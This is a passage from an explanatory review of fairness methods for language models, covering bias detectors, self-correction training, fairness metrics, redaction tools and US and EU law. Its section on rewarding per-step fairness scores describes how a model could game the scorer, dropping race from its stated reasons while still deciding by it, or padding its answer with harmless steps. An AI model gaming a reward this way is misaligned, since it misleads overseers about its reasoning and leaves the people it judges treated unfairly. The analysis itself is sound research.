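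BiasGuard was the most accurate detector on three of the five test sets, scoring 71% to 81%. On the other two it scored 73% and 74%, while the top scores were 90% and 94%. Much of the benefit came simply from giving a model written rules. On a set of implicitly toxic texts, adding the rules to GPT-4o's prompt raised its accuracy from 54% to 75%, while BiasGuard reached 81%. The test sets consist largely of short offensive or stereotyped statements, which differ a lot from medical or legal arguments. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify the detector's reasoning, and suggest step-by-step rewards to address this.

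### Teaching a model to correct itself

In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the model that gives the answers. They had found that models often detect a bias without correcting it. When the researchers planted a stereotyped step early in the reasoning, models wrote a word such as "Wait" in 12% to 33% of cases, but usually still reached the biased conclusion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in three stages. They first trained it on reasoning that GPT-4o had written for 10,000 BBQ questions, teaching it both to answer directly and to repair a biased answer. In the second stage, they paired a fair and a biased continuation of the same opening steps and trained the model to prefer the fair one, which left the sound opening steps unchanged. In the third, the model repeatedly revised its own answers to 5,000 unlabelled questions, and the researchers kept a final revision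 for training only if the last three versions agreed.

The second stage also includes a term that stops the model from improving only on easy examples. If $m_i$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the fair continuation in example $i$, then for a batch of $B$ examples the term favours a high value of

$$J=\frac{\left(\sum_i m_i\right)^2}{B\sum_i m_i^2}$$

Two examples with values of 2 and 2 give $J=1$, while values of 4 and 0 give $J=0.5$. Feng and colleagues use "fairness" to mean equal progress across training examples, not equal treatment of groups of people.

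The model's average score on eight tests rose from 77.5 to 81.7. About two-thirds of that gain came from two tests, one on credit decisions and one on school science. None of the eight covered medicine or criminal justice. When the researchers asked the models to correct their own answers, the untrained model's average fell by 13.5 points and the trained model's rose by 0.4, so the training taught the model to revise its answers without lowering its score.

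On 1,000 BBQ questions, wrong answers fell from 89 to 26, and those with stereotyped reasoning fell from 26 to 6. But the share of all reasoning steps that contained a stereotype fell only slightly, from 9.3% to 8.0%. Some of the remaining steps may mention a stereotype only to reject it, as Wu and colleagues saw in other models.

Feng and colleagues also report that the method works on Llama-3.1-8B, but this evidence is doubtful. Most of their scores for the trained Llama model match those for Qwen to the last decimal place, which suggests a copying error.

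### If the score became the reward

Neither BiasGuard nor Self-Debias uses a fairness score for each step as the reward in reinforcement learning, and Hall and colleagues leave that to future work. The closest example is BiasGRPO, which uses a reward model that scores whole answers. BiasGRPO reduced toxic language and stereotyped answers in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and did better than two other training methods. But it did not test whether the model's decisions about otherwise identical people became more equal.

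Step scores could change the reasons a model gives without making its decisions fairer. Hall and colleagues describe a 33-year-old African American man with 11 prior charges, for whom two chains both conclude that the risk is high. The chain with a statement that race doesn't settle the question scores 0.829, and the one with race listed as a risk factor scores 0.698. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO batch, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make the second kind of text rarer without changing the decision. That decision may be sound, given the 11 prior charges. But the advantages would be the same if race had been the deciding factor, and the model would learn to leave race out of its reasons while still basing its decisions on it.

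Averaging the scores creates another loophole. One biased step with a score of 0.4 and three harmless steps with scores of 0.9 have an average of 0.775. If the model adds six more harmless steps that also score 0.9, the average rises to 0.85, although the biased step is still there.

In general, models trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better, as *VeriGate* (2026) explains.

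A model can also be biased when its written reasoning contains nothing a text scorer would flag. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports hiring tests in which interview rates differed by up to 15% between groups. Neither a keyword search nor an advanced model found any mention of race or gender in the justifications, so all the justifications would have earned a reward for fair-sounding reasons.

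In related work, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025, *Aligned but Blind*) compared Llama 3 70B before and after ordinary safety training, which turns a text predictor into a well-behaved assistant. After training, biased answers fell from 50% to 8% when they asked directly whether "black" goes with things such as guilt or weapons, but biased matches rose from 64% to 91% when they asked the model to match the words itself. The trained model seems to have read "black" and "white" as colours, which did not trigger its caution about race. With names that indicated race, only 38.5% of matches were biased, so the result may not extend to a case file that makes a defendant's race clear.

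Sun and colleagues reduced the bias in a smaller Llama model by making its internal representation of these words more about race. This is a reason to be careful with a scorer that penalises every mention of race, because it could train a model out of recognising that race is present and setting it aside.

Developers could reward equal treatment directly instead. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes training on paired prompts like those in counterfactual audits. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for helpfulness made the model's treatment of such pairs less equal, and rewarding similar treatment limited this effect while improving helpfulness. For the 49-year-old with chest tightness, the reward would depend on whether the model recommends the second troponin test as often for a woman as for a man, whatever reasons it writes down. A step scorer could then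 check those reasons separately, and the model would not have been trained to satisfy it.

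## What mitigation costs and which kind of equality it serves

A developer who rewards a model for recommending the second troponin test equally often to men and women assumes that fairness means giving the same answer to people who differ only in sex. A hospital might care more about whether the model misses heart attacks equally often in men and women, and a cardiologist might want it to account for how heart disease differs between the sexes. A method that improves one of these can worsen another, so its drawbacks depend partly on which kind of equality the developer wants.

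### Same answers, equal errors or relevant differences

The argument for giving everyone the same answer is that each person should be judged as an individual. A defendant should be judged on his own conduct, and a judge who adds a year to his sentence because of his race wrongs him even if average sentences are equal across races. This standard is also easy to test with a counterfactual audit. But a model can pass such an audit and still miss more skin cancers in dark-skinned patients than in others.

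People who favour equal error rates argue that a patient whose cancer that model misses is harmed whatever the reason for the miss. Comparing error rates can also reveal harm from cues that no tester thought to vary, such as a dialect or an address. But error rates are group averages, so they can be equal even if one woman gets worse advice because of her sex.

Others argue that identical treatment is itself unfair when people's situations differ. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of a clothing shop that bans headwear at work. The shop can refuse to allow a job applicant's baseball cap, but it may have to allow a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for religious practice. This view can be abused, since people have long defended prejudice as the recognition of real differences. Anyone who relies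 on a difference should be able to show that it exists and bears on the decision.

### Why equal errors and equally reliable flags conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that some of these aims are mathematically incompatible. For a model that flags defendants as likely to reoffend, a group's base rate, $p$, is the share of its members who would reoffend. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders the model fails to flag, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. The predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are right.

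Within a group, the share of people who reoffend and get a flag is $p(1-\text{FNR})$. The share who get a flag and do not reoffend is $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. Dividing wrong flags by right ones gives

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}=\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR})$$

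If a model has the same predictive value and the same miss rate in two groups, the false-positive rate in each group depends only on its base rate. Suppose that in both groups 70% of flags are right and the model misses 30% of reoffenders, but the base rates are 50% and 30%. The false-positive rates are then 30% and about 13%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Would reoffend | 50 | 30 |
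| Would reoffend, flagged | 35 | 21 |
| Would not reoffend, flagged | 15 | 9 |
| Share of flags that are right | 35/50 = 70% | 21/30 = 70% |
| Miss rate | 15/50 = 30% | 9/30 = 30% |
| False-positive rate | 15/50 = 30% | 9/70 ≈ 13% |

The identity doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a human judge. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or every flag is correct.

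If a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, this gap means that people in group A who would never reoffend serve about two months more on average than such people in group B. A developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 13% and keep 70% of the group's flags correct, but the model would then miss 70% of the group's reoffenders. Alternatively, the developer could give both groups a false-positive rate of 20% and a miss rate of 30%, but then 78% of flags would be correct in group A and 60% in group B.

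The dispute over COMPAS follows this pattern. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. ProPublica complained about unequal false-positive rates, the company that makes COMPAS replied that its flags were equally reliable for both groups, and both were right. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be best to let reliability differ, for example by using a different cut-off score for each group. But then two defendants with identical files could get different recommendations because of their race, and people who want the same answer for everyone object to that.

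The conflict is smaller when the base rates are closer. If they were 50% and 45% in the last example, flags would be right 78% and 74% of the time, a difference a court might accept. Recorded base rates also leave out anyone the police did not catch. Chouldechova points out that, in the statistics then available, US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

### Choosing a reward

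Each training reward favours one kind of equality, whether or not the developer intended it.

| What the reward favours | Equality it serves | What can stay unequal |
|---|---|---|
| The same recommendation for matched patients | Same answers | Error rates, if the model understands some groups' cases less well |
| Correct diagnoses, with extra weight for under-represented groups | Error rates | The reliability of a positive diagnosis |
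| Accurate probabilities | The reliability of predictions | Missed cases and false alarms |

EQPO's mixed results are consistent with the second row, since its parity gap widened on the two models where its detection gap narrowed.

For the third row, a developer can have the model state a probability $q$ that the patient is ill and reward it with $1-(y-q)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the patient turns out to be ill and 0 if not. The expected reward is highest when $q$ equals the true probability $p$, so raising or lowering the estimate for any group away from $p$ reduces the expected reward. The hospital can then set its own cut-off for treatment and justify it openly.

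A reward that only penalises a gap between groups is risky, because the model can close the gap by doing worse for the group it served better. Detection rates can be equal because the model detects no cancer in anyone, as happened when Qwen assessed skin lesions. The reward therefore has to depend on accuracy as well.

Which kind of equality to prioritize depends on which mistake does more harm. In the emergency department, missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test, so equal detection rates should come first. Before a trial, a false positive can jail someone who would not have reoffended, so equal false-positive rates are more important.

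### When identity belongs in the reasoning

Sex can affect a risk estimate without affecting what the doctor should do. In an invented example, 10% of men and 5% of women with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack, and a normal electrocardiogram halves the odds. A man's risk then falls to 5.3% and a woman's to 2.6%. A hospital that repeats the troponin test whenever the risk exceeds 1% would repeat it for both.

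A doctor can reasonably use ancestry as a reason to test for sickle-cell disease, but should not use it to rule the disease out. People with Mediterranean, Middle Eastern or Indian ancestry can have it too, and a blood test is much more reliable than a guess from the patient's appearance. Once the result is available, ancestry adds little to the diagnosis.

Juvenile law makes one part of a defendant's identity, age, relevant to sentencing. The US Supreme Court has barred both the death penalty and mandatory life sentences without parole for crimes committed before the age of 18. A model trained to recommend the same sentence regardless of the defendant's age would sometimes recommend an unlawful one.

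Medicine can adopt a group difference on poor grounds, as it did when it adjusted kidney function for race. US laboratories estimated kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and raised the result if the patient was Black. A widely used 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159, so an estimate of 18 became 20.9. US patients can generally start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant once their estimate is 20 or below, so the adjustment could delay a transplant. In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

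Race was a crude stand-in for whatever made creatinine levels differ, and many doctors assumed without good evidence that the cause was muscle mass. Without race, the new creatinine equation slightly underestimates kidney function in Black patients on average and overestimates it in others. Using creatinine together with cystatin C, a blood marker that depends less on muscle, reduces these errors. A language model could still repeat the old race adjustment because it appears in many years of medical literature.

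Leaving race out is not always better for minority patients. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zink and colleagues, which found that race adjustments can help correct for disparities in the quality of medical data. For example, if a hospital records family history less completely for Black patients, a blank entry is weaker evidence of low risk for them than for white patients. A developer should therefore ask what a patient's identity is a proxy for, whether a doctor could measure that directly, and who is harmed if the assumption is wrong.

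### When models ignore real differences

Most fairness tests give models higher scores for ignoring identity. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions about pairs of groups, half of which required distinguishing between the groups and half of which required treating them alike. Some questions were factual, such as whom a synagogue may lawfully prefer when hiring a director. Others required value judgements, such as which of two remarks would be more harmful.

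The main measure, difference awareness, is the share of correct answers on questions where a distinction is right. A second measure, contextual awareness, is lower when the model also makes distinctions on questions that call for equal treatment. It equals $A/(A+U)$, where $A$ is the number of correct distinctions and $U$ is the number of distinctions on questions that call for equal treatment.

The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o scored 0.97 to 0.99 on older fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on either of the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. When the researchers told three of the larger models to avoid bias, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would over-correct and say that neither sex was. Prompts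 that encouraged models to notice differences made them draw more unwarranted distinctions.

The value questions are weaker evidence. One is about whether to make a greater effort to recruit Black or white management analysts, and the answer scored as correct is "Black Americans". Someone who believes in treating everyone the same would choose "no additional effort", so a low score may reflect a different view of fairness. The legal questions are stronger evidence, but they come from only 66 scenarios, and none of the eight question sets covers medical differences.

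In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, on the value questions. They propose that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they must also decide, in the same step, what follows from those differences. As a remedy, they prompted models to decide whether the case calls for different treatment before answering. This prompt gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

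The two-step prompt moved part of the problem to the first step, where the model labels whether a question calls for treating groups differently. Half of the questions in each set did, but GPT-5.6 Luna labelled 97% of the recruitment questions that way and only 11% of those on cultural appropriation. The difference awareness score doesn't count unwarranted distinctions, so a prompt that leads a model to draw distinctions everywhere can raise it. Even when the researchers supplied the correct label for the first step, final answers hardly improved on two of the four question sets.

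Over-correction can also affect only part of a group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites a 2025 audit by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 randomised CVs. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave Black men lower scores while over-correcting in favour of Black women. A test that compared only Black and white applicants would average the two effects and could detect little bias.

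### Hiding identity from the decision-maker

Instead of training a model to use identity correctly, developers can try to remove identity from the case. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that this cannot fully work for language models, because ordinary text is full of clues to who people are. For example, models can guess the age, sex and location of Reddit users from their posts. Deleting such clues can also distort the text or remove facts that matter, such as sex and pregnancy, which the paper describes as essential factors in some medical decisions.

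A California law requires prosecutors to make their first charging decision from a police narrative without names, explicit mentions of race or descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated their tool bc2, which uses GPT-4.1 to remove this information as well as locations, hairstyles and eye colour. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

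In tests on 1,067 police reports from across the United States, 3.3% of the narratives still contained information that California requires prosecutors' offices to remove. The researchers also tested how well a statistical model could predict whether the arrested person was white. The score in the table is the chance that the model ranks a case with a non-white suspect above a case with a white suspect from the same county, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

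| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.821 |
| After the removals California requires | 0.702 |
| After all of bc2's removals | 0.627 |
| Only the county's population, the alleged offence and basic features of the text | 0.529 |

About 59% of the signal above the baseline remains under the state's rule, and about a third remains under bc2. These figures hold only if the redaction misses nothing. They also depend on another language model's ratings of racial clues, and an experienced local prosecutor might notice more or fewer clues.

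The remaining clues can include clothing, religion, housing, cars and ways of speaking. Walia and colleagues would generally keep a victim's exact words, even in African American English, because prosecutors need an accurate account of the facts. Removing locations can also hide facts that matter to the charge, for instance where the law sets a heavier penalty for an offence near a school.

Prosecutors may also guess at missing information. In a county where most suspects belong to one disadvantaged group, a prosecutor might assume that every suspect does and treat them all more harshly. This would reduce racial differences in charging by making everyone worse off. The researchers have completed a randomised trial of the procedure's effect on charging, but this paper does not include the results.

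Hiding a person's race or sex from the model suits charging and bail decisions better than medical ones. Race should play no part in a charging decision, so removing it loses little useful information, and a court can do so with any commercial model. For the 49-year-old with chest tightness, hiding her sex would also hide which troponin threshold applies, and her medicines or past operations might reveal her sex anyway. Training can in principle teach a model to use sex to choose the threshold and ignore it when deciding whether to repeat the test, but the developer needs access to the model and examples of both kinds of decision.

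Hiding race also does not improve a model that recognises cancer poorly on dark skin, and the hospital's auditors still need to know patients' race to find the gap in accuracy.

### The price of each method

The UK Government guidance rates the main ways of reducing bias:

| Method | Computing cost | Delay for the user | Risk to usefulness | Bias reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Minimal | Low | Low | Moderate |
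| Filtering the output | Low | Low | Medium | Moderate |
| Fine-tuning on under-represented groups | High | None | Low | High |
| Reinforcement learning from human ratings | Very high | None | Medium | High |
| Agreement among several models | High | High | Low | High |

The guidance recommends starting with the methods that need less computing and keeping changes to the model itself for critical uses. That makes sense for saving computation, but the "low" risk rating for prompts is too optimistic for medicine and law. Telling models to avoid bias caused new errors in the tests by Ramineni and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, and a wrong answer can harm a patient.

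The methods also differ in who pays and how often. A developer pays once to train a model, while a hospital that compares several models pays again for every patient. Under the guidance, organisations should record which trade-offs they accepted and who approved them. For a triage tool, the hospital could record how many extra blood tests it will accept to avoid one missed heart attack.

Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose model can be fair in every use, because each population and task calls for a different standard. They add that combining fair models does not necessarily produce a fair system. For example, a summariser might omit as many details from men's notes as from women's, but the details missing from women's notes could be the ones a triage model needs. They acknowledge that their argument is not a mathematical proof. It is a good reason to distrust a general certificate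 of fairness, but a hospital can still test its whole system on its own patients for one task.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The rule that implements it (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to an *ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet*, hospitals and other covered organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The provision on these tools took effect on 1 May 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, 2025).

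These duties do not require a hospital to remove sex or race from a tool. A language model that reads clinical notes arguably counts as a tool that uses such traits, since notes usually state the patient's sex and age. If the hospital hid these details from the model, it might no longer have to identify the tool, but the ban on discrimination would still apply.

In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) ended disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI, the civil rights law on race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another without intent to discriminate. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* reports that the change took effect immediately. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same change to its own Title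 VI rules in December 2025. A gap in error rates between groups is therefore less likely, on its own, to lead to federal action under Title VI. Section 1557 remains in use, and in September HHS (2026) found that Duke's medical school had violated both Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions.

The EU AI Act's high-risk systems include those that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law and those that triage emergency patients. Kitahara and Yamaguchi list the main duties for high-risk systems as documented risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight alone may be a weak protection. In a hiring experiment they cite, 528 people worked with simulated, racially biased models and followed their recommendations up to 90% of the time. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European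 Commission proposed a delay, so hospitals and courts need to check which date applies to their system.

Training by group raises legal questions. The EU Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. In the United States, Lucas (2026) reports in *HHS Restores Individual-Based Civil Rights* that the director of the HHS civil rights office said the department would not press hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". That statement does not itself forbid hospitals to measure gaps between groups. Wang and colleagues note that recent US law has moved towards ignoring group differences but does not necessarily prohibit algorithms that recognise them.

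The legal risk probably depends on how a method uses race. Separate cut-off scores for racial groups carry the most risk, because race directly changes the decision about an individual. Giving a racial group more weight during training is less direct, and it is unclear how US courts would treat it. Training on matched pairs is probably the easiest to defend, since developers use race labels only to teach the model to give the same answer whatever the patient's race.
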